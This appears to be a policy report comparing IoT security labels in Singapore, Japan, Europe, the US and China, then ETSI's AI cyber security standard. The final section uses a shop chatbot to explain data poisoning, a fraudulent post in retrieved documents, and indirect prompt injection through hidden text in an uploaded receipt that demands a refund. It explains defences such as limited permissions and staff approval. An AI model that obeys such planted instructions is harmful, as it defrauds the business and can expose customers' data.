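The total had risen to 870 products by mid-February 2026, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. CSA's public list of registered products, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, had only 516 entries at about the same time. Labels last three years, so most of the difference is presumably expired labels.

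The ten newest entries on that list were all Wi-Fi routers. The total of 870 is a poor measure of what a voluntary label can achieve, because it doesn't separate makers who applied because buyers wanted a label from those who applied because the law required one. A better measure would be the share of cameras or light bulbs on sale in Singapore that have a label, since their makers can choose whether to apply.

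Still, nine of those ten routers, all from the Taiwanese electronics company ASUS, were at Level 2, although the law required only Level 1. ASUS may have thought a second star would help sell routers, expected a stricter rule, or already done most of the necessary work to comply with Europe's radio rules. In November 2026, the latest entries on CSA's *CLS Full Product List* were two TP-Link routers at Level 4, at least one of them for the telecoms company Singtel. Unlike a household, a company that buys thousands of routers can insist on a laboratory test.

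In March 2026, Singapore's government tightened the rule, announcing that home routers would have to meet Level 2 by the end of 2027. The ministry explained that attackers had infected more than 2,700 devices in Singapore, including routers, and added them to a global botnet that investigators uncovered in 2025. It called the Level 1 requirements insufficient against attacks on weak encryption, authentication and storage. The Atlantic Council had suggested in 2022 that Singapore gradually require Level 2, which would be easy to administer because both levels rest on the maker's declaration. This reliance on declarations also weakens the new rule, because nobody has to test whether a router meets the added requirements.

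Singapore's label began as information for shoppers and is slowly becoming a condition of sale. MDDI has told Parliament that it is reviewing whether other products, such as internet-connected cameras, should need an assessment.

### Finland, Germany and Japan

Finland's communications agency, Traficom, started its label in 2019, a year before Singapore. The label has a single grade, and someone other than the maker must assess the product. Germany's label also has one grade but is based on the maker's declaration, which the BSI, the federal cyber security agency, checks for plausibility. The German label links to a BSI web page about the product, where the agency can warn of a flaw that appears after the sale, whereas stars printed on a box can't be updated.

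Japan's scheme, JC-STAR, began in 2025 and has four levels, like Singapore's. Makers declare their own compliance at the lower two and need an outside assessment at the upper two. Even the lowest level apparently takes some effort, since the Japanese testing company Valtes began selling help with preparing for it in October 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *バルテス、IoT製品向け「JC-STAR適合ラベル取得支援サービス」を提供開始 「★1」取得準備をサポート* (2026). Such help is useful to small makers, but the fees add to the fixed cost of a label.

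These labels look similar but involve quite different amounts of checking. Singapore's agreements with other countries allow a rough comparison. CSA treats a German label as equal to its own Level 2, and a South Korean certificate of the middle grade or above as equal to Level 3. A laboratory must test the product for those South Korean grades.

Buyers will also learn less from the Finnish and German labels from December 2027, when every connected camera on sale in the European Union will have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires more than the old baseline did. Shoppers could then assume that any camera meets the baseline, unless they distrust the makers' declarations or the officials who check them. An outside test would still help those who do, so the Finnish design has better prospects than the German one.

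### What buyers say they would pay

Experiments suggest that people value security when a label shows it to them. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (Johnson et al., 2020), participants chose between hypothetical devices that differed in price, features and security label. They were significantly more likely to pick a device with a label than one without. They would generally pay the most for better features, but for two of the labels they would pay as much for security as for features.

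This supports the theory, but the participants spent no money. A person who says she would pay £10 more for a secure camera gets to feel responsible without paying it. The label also keeps appearing on the screen, so she knows the researchers are interested in it.

Buyers can understand a security label and still not choose the safer device. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2021) showed individual label entries to 1,371 people recruited online. Participants mostly recognised which entries meant more risk. For example, they saw more danger in a device whose maker sold their data. But they didn't always want the safer device, sometimes because they expected it to be more trouble to use.

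Emami-Naeini and colleagues then tried to approximate real purchases more closely in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023). They recruited 180 people for a two-phase experiment and designed the payments so that participants did best by stating what a device was truly worth to them. They varied five security and privacy features, shown one at a time or together on a label. Participants still paid a significant premium for better practices. The premium was largest for cloud storage that didn't identify them and smallest for two-factor authentication, mainly because it is inconvenient.

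That result is much harder to dismiss, although 180 people is a small sample. Participants paid most for a feature that protects their own privacy and least for one that keeps intruders out of the device. This is a bad sign for using labels to stop botnets, because keeping intruders out is the protection that other people on the internet need.

Both kinds of experiment also show people the label directly, so they measure what buyers will pay once they have noticed it. The careful camera maker also needs to know how many buyers will notice it in a shop, where it competes with the price, the brand and hundreds of customer reviews. An online retailer could measure the label's effect cheaply by showing it to a random half of its visitors and comparing sales. Singapore would be a good place to run this test with cameras, because makers there can choose whether to get a label.

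### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The American label began with criteria for consumer devices that President Biden ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards laboratory, to write in 2021. NIST published the criteria in February 2022 and turned them into a consumer baseline that September. Of the ten outcomes they list, six concern the product, such as protecting data, controlling access and updating software securely, and four concern what the maker must do, such as document the product's security and accept reports of flaws.

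NIST, like ETSI, specified outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. But it counted the phone app and the maker's cloud service as parts of the product, so a maker that stored customers' recordings on an unprotected server would not meet the criteria. Someone still had to write tests for the ten outcomes and decide who would run them.

The FCC announced the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for consumer IoT products, in July 2023 and adopted the rules in March 2024. Under the FCC order, a maker has an accredited laboratory test its product and then applies to a label administrator, a private organisation that grants or refuses the mark. A lead administrator coordinates the others and recommends the standards, the tests and the design of the label.

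The mark is voluntary. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) argues that a label can succeed only if government and industry cooperate willingly, and cites substantial support for this view in comments to the agency. A trade association for home electronics installers, for example, argued that the programme had to be voluntary to gain momentum. Such support was to be expected, since companies seldom ask for compulsory tests of their own products.

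In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions, an American product-testing company, as lead administrator of the Cyber Trust Mark program and conditionally approved 11 label administrators. UL delivered its recommendations on technical requirements and label design in June 2025 (Covington, *FCC Opens Application Window for New Cyber Trust Mark Program Lead Administrator*, 2026).

The programme stopped the same month. Brendan Carr, whom President Trump had made chairman of the FCC, had ordered an inquiry into UL's ties to China. Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* reports that the concerns included testing sites in China. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* reports that UL was also part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm.

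Anne Neuberger, who had worked on the label as a White House official under Biden, replied that UL had laboratories around the world and that the FCC could simply require it to test outside China. Techdirt's *Brendan Carr's Baseless Xenophobia Derails New FCC 'Internet Of Things' (IOT) Device* (2025) was a much harsher criticism of the inquiry. The worry had some basis, because a company that approves security products learns a lot about their weaknesses. Moving the tests would have addressed most of it, but not any influence that came through the joint venture. The FCC could also have kept developing the tests while it investigated the company.

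One label administrator, run by the wireless industry's trade association, left in August 2025. In November an industry representative said that the review was winding down and that the FCC would ask for comments on technical requirements "relatively soon" (Friedman, 2025, *Consumer tech group anticipates next steps in IoT cyber labeling program*). UL withdrew on 19 December, saying that it had delivered many of the foundations of its role and mentioning unspecified "other considerations".

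On 13 April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices, as lead administrator. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) states that the government will not pay for any of the work. The label administrators share the lead administrator's costs, and ioXt accepts the risk of a loss. This spares taxpayers the expense, but it leaves the publicity campaign, on which buyers' awareness depends, to organisations that do not yet earn anything from the label.

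### Renewal, and the wait for a first product

The FCC released detailed proposals on 27 October 2026 and published them officially on 23 November, with comments due by 23 December. Manufacturers would have to renew each product's certification every three years and show that the product meets current requirements, including any added since the last certification. A stakeholder committee had recommended renewal every five years to reduce the burden on manufacturers, but FCC staff answered that threats change too fast for a five-year interval.

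Three years seems a reasonable term for a label, and Singapore already uses it. Under a five-year rule, a camera certified in 2027 could still display the mark in 2032 based on tests from 2027. However, a maker that has stopped selling a model has little reason to renew its label, and the old cameras stay in people's homes. The label's QR code may help, since it would link to information on how long the maker promises security support.

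The FCC also asks whether baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products should face more frequent checks after they go on sale. Such checks are the most obvious omission from Singapore's lower levels. Other proposals deal with counterfeit labels, complaints and products that stop complying, or are meant to ensure that QR codes lead to a government-hosted address.

No product carries the mark yet. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (August 2026) added two more administrators but repeated that conditional approval doesn't allow them to authorise the label. Before any of them can, the FCC has to adopt the standards and tests, and the administrator has to be accredited against them. The October proposals leave the security controls and the methods for testing them to be worked out, according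 to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*.

Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge, hopes products with the mark will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026). This timeline is possible but tight. Administrators have up to six months after the standards take effect to obtain accreditation. If the standards took effect in April 2027, some administrators might not be ready until October, leaving less than three months to approve products before the end of the year. Even on this schedule, more than four years would have passed since the announcement, whereas Singapore issued 176 labels in the first 21 months of its scheme.

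Federal purchasing could have given makers an early reason to apply. The IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 restricts agencies from buying connected devices that would put them in breach of NIST's security guidelines, but it doesn't mention the mark. A presidential order of January 2025 told officials to change the purchasing rules so that, by 4 January 2027, vendors of consumer devices to the government would have to supply products with the mark. The Trump administration kept this instruction when it revised the order in June 2025. The date is now a month away, and no products with the mark are available to buy.

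### Demand, administration or law

The American label has failed so far because of its administration. Buyers have not had a chance to choose or ignore labeled products, so the delay does not show whether they want the label. Most of the delay came from the inquiry, the search for a new lead administrator, and recommendations that were awaiting action by the FCC.

Defenders of the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark can fairly say that nobody has tried it. In *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* (Collins, 2026), Grace Burkard, ioXt's director of operations, argues that plenty of products already have good security, but buyers have no easy way to identify them and won't test a smart plug at home before buying it. A product either has the mark or doesn't, which is easier to understand than a star rating. Independent laboratories would test the app and the cloud service as well as the device.

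As designed, this is a much better label than Singapore's Level 1, because every product with the mark would have passed a laboratory test, and a dishonest maker couldn't get it just by filling in a form. But a single grade gives makers no reason to do more than pass, and testing every product costs more, so makers of cheap devices are less likely to apply. The head of ioXt, quoted in a statement by the ioXt Alliance, calls the mark "a structural shift" in how IoT security is communicated, but no product carries it.

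*Comments of Consumer Reports* (Higginbotham and Brookman, 2023) adds that a label would help employers and retailers as well as households. This may be the best argument for a label, because a large shop can decide once to stock only labelled cameras, and then its customers don't have to notice the label. In Britain, every maker in the 2025 samples from Argos, Currys and John Lewis had a policy for reporting security flaws, so big retailers can end up with more compliant suppliers. But the British shops were backed by a law, and American shops would have to turn away cheap products by choice.

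American law currently gives makers a reason to hesitate before using the mark. Wiley points out that the FCC declined to override state law or to give companies that use the mark protection from lawsuits. The mark is a public claim about security, and customers' lawyers may quote it in court after a hack. A rival that says nothing about security takes less risk. Legal protection for labelled products would encourage applications, though it could also shield a company that passed the test and then neglected its updates. Congress or the states could make the protection conditional on continued patches.

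Singapore has run its labeling scheme competently and with low fees for six years, but it still needed a legal requirement for the devices that worried it most. Shoppers may want labeled devices, as experiments suggest, but their demand doesn't influence manufacturers that never apply for a label, and those manufacturers' cameras are the most likely to end up in a botnet.

Voluntary labels made Singapore's law easier to write. When the government wanted stricter rules for routers, it already had a list of requirements, approved laboratories and an application form, so it could raise the compulsory level from one to two. British law now accepts certain labels from Singapore and Japan as proof of compliance for much the same reason. A government that expects to regulate later can use a voluntary label to develop and test the requirements and procedures it will need, even if few shoppers look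 at the label.

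## Recognition of standards and tests between countries

Under mutual recognition, two countries accept each other's labels, certificates or tests. When Britain began to accept Singaporean and Japanese labels, for example, makers of cameras with those labels no longer had to prove the same thing again to British officials. Mutual recognition goes further than agreeing on requirements. Shared requirements let a maker sell one design in both countries, but it may still have to file two applications and pay two fees. Countries have largely agreed on core requirements for home devices, but they accept each other's proof of compliance much less often, and mostly where that proof was already cheap to obtain.

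### Nine countries out of fourteen

The industry survey *Consumer IoT Device Cybersecurity Standards, Policies, and Certification Schemes* (Hennessey and Sullivan-Trainor, 2023) described "a fragmented picture globally", and Omdia's *Consumer IoT Device Cybersecurity Standards, Policies, and Certification Schemes 2025 Update* (2025) repeated the phrase. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, sponsored both surveys while developing its own security certification for devices, so it has an interest in makers believing that the existing rules are fragmented.

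The surveys' own figures suggest more agreement than that. Of the 14 countries they covered whose governments were active on device security, nine referred to the European Standard, ETSI's EN 303 645. In the 2023 table, three of the other five (China, Spain and Thailand) referred to no standard. Only South Korea and the United States used a different text, and the American one gives the European Standard as an example of how to show conformity.

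A reference to a standard can mean very little, though, so it is better to compare the requirements themselves. The lowest grade of China's new security label covers the same three subjects as British and Australian law and the lowest level of Singapore's label. The draft rules for that grade, in SESEC's *Translation of China’s Cybersecurity Labeling Management Measures (Draft for Comment)* (2026), ban weak or common default passwords and require continued software updates and a system for handling and patching flaws.

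Countries agree less on other requirements. Singapore's Level 1 uses 13 provisions of the European Standard, while British law uses four. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires years of free updates. For cameras, China's guide also covers secure start-up, activity logs and physical ports.

The worldwide standards bodies ISO and IEC might have settled these differences, but they were late. They published general guidelines for connected devices (ISO/IEC 27400) in 2022 and their baseline (ISO/IEC 27402) in November 2023, more than three years after ETSI's. Guidance on home automation (ISO/IEC 27403) followed in June 2024. By then many governments had already chosen the European text. In the 2023 survey, only Brazil referred to the ISO/IEC baseline, which was still a draft, and it also referred to ETSI's.

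A newer standard, ISO/IEC 27404, may prove more useful. ISO (2025) published it in October 2025, and it describes how to run a labelling scheme, including how to assess products and maintain labels. It also covers mutual recognition, according to EVS's *ISO/IEC 27404:2025* (2025). A country now planning a label can copy these procedures, which should make its label easier for other countries to accept.

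### What the agreements accept

Singapore has been the most active in signing agreements. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026) lists five partners. Britain and Japan have a separate agreement with each other.

| Countries | Date | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Finland | 2021 | Nothing new, since Finland closed its label on 31 July 2025 |
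| Singapore and Germany | Signed 2022 | Singapore treats a German label as its own Level 2 |
| Singapore and South Korea | Signed 2024 | Singapore treats the middle Korean grade or above as its own Level 3 |
| Britain and Singapore | From 1 January 2026 | Any Singaporean label counts as compliance in Britain; British compliance shortens an application for Level 1 |
| Britain and Japan | From 1 January 2026 | Japan's lowest label counts as compliance in Britain; British compliance shortens an application for that label |
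| Japan and Singapore | From 1 June 2026 | Each country's label shortens an application for the other's lowest level |

The agreements are easy to leave. The *Memorandum of Cooperation on Mutual Recognition of IoT Security Regimes* (METI, 2025), which Japan's economy ministry signed with Britain, is not legally binding. It lasts three years and then renews automatically, but either country can end it with six months' notice. But Britain has written its side into law. Since 4 December 2025, a valid label has counted as meeting all three British duties and has replaced the statement of compliance.

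In Hansard's *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025), an MP asked how the government had judged the schemes in Singapore and Japan to be equivalent. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the schemes' maturity and how long they had been running. This was a weak argument for Japan, whose label was eight months old. His other argument, that both schemes follow the European Standard, was much stronger. Singapore's Level 1 includes all four provisions that British law uses, and Japan's lowest level fully covers them.

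Britain grants more recognition than it receives in these agreements. This is reasonable because a Singaporean label shows that a laboratory has reviewed the maker's evidence on at least 13 provisions, while a British statement is only the maker's claim to have met three duties. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025) describes the British duties as equivalent to Level 1, but the duties omit nine of Level 1's provisions.

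A label saves a maker little, because it replaces only a short document that the maker could have written itself. Narayan had no figure for the extra trade he expected, though he said small firms had told the government the change would help them export. British officials may gain more than makers. Most products that Britain's regulator checked in its first year broke the law, so a reviewed label is better evidence than a maker's own statement.

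Japan and Singapore compared their schemes line by line in METI's *Memorandum of Cooperation on Mutual Recognition of Internet-of-Things Security Schemes* (2026). Japan's lowest level fully meets 12 of Singapore's 13 provisions and partly meets the other, which covers the cryptography that protects updates. Singapore's Level 1 fully meets only 7 of Japan's 16 requirements, partly meets 3 and doesn't meet 6. The two governments also agreed to treat products at every level as if they were at the lowest, so a camera that withstood days of attacks in a Singaporean laboratory gets the same recognition in Japan as one whose maker only submitted documents.

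Under the agreement, the fees for getting both labels depend on which country a maker applies to first. IPA, the agency that runs the Japanese label, lists them in *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR* (2026). A maker that starts in Singapore pays S$57 and a laboratory's bill there, then 140,000 yen in Japan instead of the usual 198,000. A maker that starts in Japan pays 198,000 yen, then S$51 in Singapore, where it doesn't need a laboratory.

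Fourteen months after Singapore made laboratory reviews compulsory at its lower levels, it let makers avoid them by first getting Japan's self-declared label. Starting in Japan adds 58,000 yen (about S$500) in fees, but is cheaper overall if the laboratory would have charged more than that.

Recognition can weaken checks in this way even when the written requirements match, so governments are right to be wary of chains of agreements. Suppose a maker used its British statement to get a Singaporean label, then used that label to get a Japanese one. Each office might assume that the one before it had checked the product closely. Both Japanese agreements, which are not binding, exclude labels that a maker obtained through an agreement with a third country. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations are binding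 but don't include this exclusion, and Britain could usefully add it.

### One camera in six markets

The TP-Link Tapo C260 is a home security camera with a Singaporean Level 1 label. The label is valid from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2028 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *TP-Link Tapo C260*, 2025). Suppose the maker of a similar camera with only that label wants to sell it in five more markets and get a security label wherever one exists.

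| Market | Requirements | Proof accepted | What the maker must repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 13 provisions at Level 1; voluntary for cameras | Label, after a laboratory reviews the evidence | Nothing until the label expires |
| Britain | Three legal duties | The maker's statement, or a Singaporean or Japanese label | Nothing while the label is valid |
| Japan | 16 requirements at the lowest level; voluntary | Japanese label, with a shorter checklist for holders of a Singaporean one | Evidence on nine requirements, an application and a fee |
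| European Union | Radio rules now; Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | The maker's declaration if it fully applies a cited standard; otherwise usually an outside assessment | The whole assessment, once for each law |
| United States | No federal baseline; state laws such as California's | None required before sale; no label available yet | A laboratory test, if the maker later wants the Cyber Trust Mark |
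| China | Three grades for cameras; voluntary | Test report filed with a Chinese institute | All the tests and the filing |

The camera itself would need few changes. A unique password, a contact for flaw reports and a working update system are useful in all six markets, and a maker that designs for the European Union will have done most of the engineering for the others. The paperwork is another matter. Six markets make 30 one-way combinations in which proof from one could count in another. Britain fully accepts labels from Singapore and Japan, which makes two. In four more, proof from one country shortens an application in another. No agreement on security labels or declarations appears to exist for the other 24. (Germany's agreement with Singapore covers its voluntary label but not EU law.)

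The rules also differ within the United Kingdom. According to government guidance on the *Radio Equipment (Amendment) (Northern Ireland) Regulations 2025* (2025), products covered by the EU's radio rules are exempt from the British regime when makers supply them in Northern Ireland. A shop in Belfast therefore needs the EU paperwork for the camera, even though a shop in Glasgow can rely on its Singaporean label.

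The surveys are therefore right about fragmentation if they mean that countries demand separate proof of compliance, but they exaggerate it if they mean that the requirements differ. Manufacturers would save a significant amount of money if several countries accepted one good laboratory report, while another baseline would help them very little.

### Why requirements spread

Requirements spread partly because, as Schneier argued, selling two versions of a product costs more than selling one. Suppose a secure camera costs 50p more to make than an insecure one, and selling both would cost the maker an extra £100,000 a year in software work, testing and stock. A maker that sells 150,000 cameras a year outside the EU would save only £75,000 by using the cheaper design there, so it sells the secure camera everywhere. If it sold 300,000 outside the EU, it would save £150,000, and selling both versions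 would be more profitable.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern the Brussels Effect in 2012. She argued that the EU can set rules for the world without anyone's agreement if several conditions hold. Its market must be too big for companies to abandon, and it must have the expertise and the will to enforce strict rules. The rules must govern something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. Finally, making one version of a product for everybody must be cheaper than making several.

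Device security seems to meet most of these conditions, but the last one holds only in part. A maker that has written a patch for German owners can send it to Brazilian owners at almost no cost. But software also makes it cheap to vary a product by country, so a maker could remove the "skip password" button from its app in Europe and keep it elsewhere. The maker would gain little from this, which is probably a better reason to expect one version than any technical difficulty. EU law would still give Brazilian owners no right to the patches, and a company that sells only through American marketplaces can ignore EU rules. The Cyber Resilience Act isn't fully in force, so nobody can yet measure its effect on cameras sold outside the EU.

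World trade law also makes it safer for a country to copy an international standard than to write its own. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, including cameras. A government that writes compulsory technical rules must base them on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim. If its rules follow such a standard, other members must presume that the rules don't obstruct trade unnecessarily, though they can try to show otherwise. A country that invents its own password rule may have to defend it.

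The ISO/IEC baseline is more valuable than its low adoption suggests, because ISO and IEC are clearly international bodies. National bodies in Europe vote on a European Standard, so a government could argue that it has no duty to follow ETSI's text because the text is regional. But the ISO/IEC text is so general that countries with very different rules could all claim to build on it.

The same agreement has a much weaker requirement for accepting proof of compliance. Members should accept the results of each other's assessments "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that the assessments give equivalent assurance. A government that doesn't trust a foreign laboratory can therefore reject its results.

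### Why proof stays national

Legal tradition is one obstacle, because each country designs its proof of compliance for its own system. Britain can easily accept a Singaporean label, since it only replaces the maker's own statement there, but the label doesn't count as proof in the European system because it is neither a cited standard nor an EU certificate.

Omdia names several organisations, including TÜV, DEKRA and SafeShark, that have built private labels on ETSI's standard, so even a shared standard can lead to competing labels. Laboratories also have an obvious motive to oppose recognition, because they earn money when makers repeat tests. Singapore's laboratories, for example, lose work whenever a maker can rely on a Japanese label instead. However, there is little direct evidence that laboratories have blocked an agreement.

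Security rivalry is probably a bigger obstacle, and it is harder to remove through negotiation. The inquiry into UL Solutions' ties to China showed that American officials could object to a tester as well as to a product. In the British debate, Narayan spoke of countries "that share our values", and the opposition's Ben Spencer warned against relying on Chinese cellular modules, the parts that connect devices to mobile networks. He said China had more than 50 percent of the international market for them.

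Recognising Japanese and Singaporean labels does little to address the worry about a foreign state's influence over suppliers. The labels cover how a camera behaves and how its maker handles flaws, and a camera full of Chinese parts can earn one. TP-Link itself began as a Chinese company. A baseline should not depend on a product's origin, because a default password is equally dangerous whoever made the camera. A government that fears foreign influence over suppliers needs a separate rule for that.

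China's own cybersecurity label took effect on 1 July 2026, and the first catalogue covers only consumer cameras, according to *China’s Cybersecurity Label Takes Effect with First Product Catalogue* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The label has one to three stars and is valid for three years. Makers can test for one or two stars in their own laboratories, but the laboratory needs Chinese accreditation to test for two. For three stars, an outside laboratory must also try to break into the product. The technical guide builds on six Chinese national standards.

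China's cybersecurity label is voluntary, but the final rules are tougher than the draft. SESEC's *Official China Cybersecurity Labeling Measures Issued with Enhanced Enforcement* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Public Security joined the two original regulators, and that violations such as faking test results now go on a company's national credit record. China Briefing's *China Cybersecurity Label Explained* (2026) advises foreign firms to expect major buyers to want the label within two to three years. Its publisher sells help with entering the Chinese market, so it has reason to stress the urgency, but a similar shift happened in Singapore, where a voluntary label became compulsory for routers.

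China's rules also require the label to align with international standards and draw on other countries' schemes. China Briefing suggests this could make a foreign maker's existing documents useful there, but the maker still has to test and file again. The rivalry may therefore affect paperwork more than the cameras. Hennessey and Sullivan-Trainor call China the world's largest manufacturing base for connected devices, and its exporters already have to build cameras that meet British and European rules.

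Some governments are trying to replace the slow process of signing bilateral agreements. Eleven countries met in October 2025 as the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (2025): Australia, Britain, Brunei, Canada, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Covering every pair of members would take 55 agreements. The agreements in the table above cover six pairs, one of them involving a Finnish label that no longer exists. A shared arrangement would be better, but the founding statement creates only a "cooperation forum" and doesn't require members to accept each other's labels.

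Companies have also asked for fewer tests. CE Pro's *Google, IoT Device Makers Signal Support for Baseline Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) reports that Google and the lock makers Schlage and Assa Abloy were among the firms that signed a letter supporting a minimum baseline and international evaluation schemes. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's certification is meant to meet this demand, but it can save makers work only where governments accept it. British law currently lists two state labels and no private certificate. The alliance would help its members more by persuading a few regulators to accept its tests than by getting a thousand makers to take them.

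An agreement with the European Union would be the most valuable of those still missing, because an outside assessment there can cost far more than a British statement or a Japanese form. The United States, China and the European Commission do not belong to the labelling initiative. Germany, Finland and Hungary do, but from December 2027 they can't let a foreign label replace the assessment that EU law requires. When an MP asked about aligning with the EU, Narayan promised only to "explore opportunities" to reduce barriers.

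## The same route for AI cyber security

Britain and ETSI have already repeated for AI much of the process they used for consumer devices. The British government published a voluntary code with thirteen principles, which ETSI turned into a technical specification and then a European Standard. The new standard is meant to protect AI systems from attackers. It took half as long to produce as the device standard, but compliance will be much harder to test.

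### From code to standard in ten months

DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The department had consulted on its plans from May to August 2024, and 80 percent of respondents endorsed them. DSIT intended from the start for ETSI to turn the code into a global standard.

| Step | Consumer devices | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Final British code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
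| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European Standard adopted | June 2020 | December 2025 |
| Time from code to European Standard | 20 months | 10 months |

A change of procedure explains part of the difference. National standards bodies spent about seven months on the device standard, holding an enquiry and then a vote. For the AI standard, they held both at once, between 8 September and 8 December 2025.

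The AI text also needed less work. ETSI had to expand the short device code into 68 provisions, but DSIT wrote the AI code like a standard, and ETSI kept most of it word for word. ETSI (2025) counted 72 items in the technical specification it announced in April, and the European Standard also has 72 provisions, so the national bodies seem to have changed little. The two timelines look more similar when measured from the start of each public consultation, at about 27 months for devices and 19 for AI.

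Britain's device law took effect five and a half years after the device code. At the same pace, a British law based on the AI code would take effect in the summer of 2030. In their statement to the UK Parliament on the AI code, ministers mentioned legislation for the most powerful AI systems. It would build on voluntary commitments by frontier developers and presumably would not cover a shop with a chatbot.

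### Thirteen principles and three main roles

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) divides the thirteen principles among five phases in the life of an AI system. The table counts a provision as a requirement if any part of it is compulsory for a company that claims to meet the standard.

| Phase | Principle | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
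| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
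| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **49** | **23** |

About two-thirds of the AI standard's provisions are requirements, compared with half in the 2020 device standard. Some of the most useful steps are only recommended, however, so the AI standard is less strict than this proportion suggests. For example, operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs. Developers must test a system's security before release, but they do not have to use independent testers.

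ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators run it within their own infrastructure, and Data Custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. One company can hold several roles, and most provisions name the role responsible. The device standard didn't need these roles because it could address nearly everything to the manufacturer. An AI product often combines a model from one company, software from another and data from a third, and without assigned roles each company could assume that another was responsible for security.

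### A customer-service chatbot under the provisions

Suppose an online furniture shop builds a customer-service chatbot on a language model that it rents from a frontier developer. The chatbot looks up orders, answers questions from product manuals, reads receipts that customers upload as PDF files, and can issue refunds. The frontier developer is a Developer under the standard. The shop is also a Developer, because it built the chatbot. It is the System Operator too, and a Data Custodian because it controls the customer records.

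The shop must analyse the threats to its chatbot, and repeat the analysis whenever it changes a setting. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) recommends mapping where data flows, then recording each threat with its likelihood, severity and countermeasures. The analysis should include abilities the shop doesn't use. For example, if the rented model can interpret photographs, an attacker might send it one, so the shop should block images or assess the risk.

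The shop then decides which threats to act on. ETSI lets it consider "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". If fraudsters trick the chatbot into one false £50 refund a week, the shop loses £2,600 a year. If a filter that stops them costs £10,000 a year, the shop can reasonably accept the loss, because it is losing its own money. But if the same trick also reveals other customers' addresses, most of that harm falls on the customers, so the shop, like the owner of an insecure camera, has too little reason to prevent it. This provision of the standard does not make the shop take more care, though data protection law may.

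Data poisoning means planting malicious material in a model's training data. The frontier developer must document where its public training data came from, and ETSI recommends recording the web address of each page and the time of collection. If a website reports that someone tampered with its pages in the first week of May, the developer can use these records to check whether it copied them that week. The records don't prevent an attack, and ETSI concedes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

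The shop has a similar problem with the documents its chatbot looks up. Suppose these include posts from a public repair forum, and a fraudster posts a false number for the shop's helpline. The record-keeping provision covers only training data, but ETSI's guide extends the advice to documents that a chatbot looks up. The standard also requires checks on data and inputs, and recommends that operators be able to restore the system to a known good state. The shop could avoid this problem by leaving the forum out.

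Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads as part of its work. For example, a fraudster uploads a receipt for a £40 lamp, with white text on the white page telling the chatbot to refund £400. An employee would see an ordinary receipt, but the chatbot also reads the hidden text and may follow it.

ETSI names this threat in the standard's introduction but not in any of its 72 provisions, so the shop has to work out which general ones apply. It must design the chatbot to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", clean the inputs and test the system before using it. The guide is more specific, and its chatbot example includes tests with instructions hidden in uploaded PDF files. If the developer can't remove the threat, it must tell the operator, who must tell the users.

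Filters will miss some hidden instructions, so the most useful provision here is probably the one that limits the chatbot's permissions on other systems to what it needs. In the guide, ETSI warns that an AI system's actions are "not fully predictable, and can be coerced by an attacker". If the shop's payment system sends refunds only to the original card, and never more than the customer paid, the fraudster can gain at most £40. The shop could also have an employee approve each refund. ETSI's guide uses this kind of approval for a chatbot feature with high legal and reputational risks. For less serious actions, such as booking appointments, it only gives staff a way to cancel them.

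### How far a laboratory can give a pass or fail

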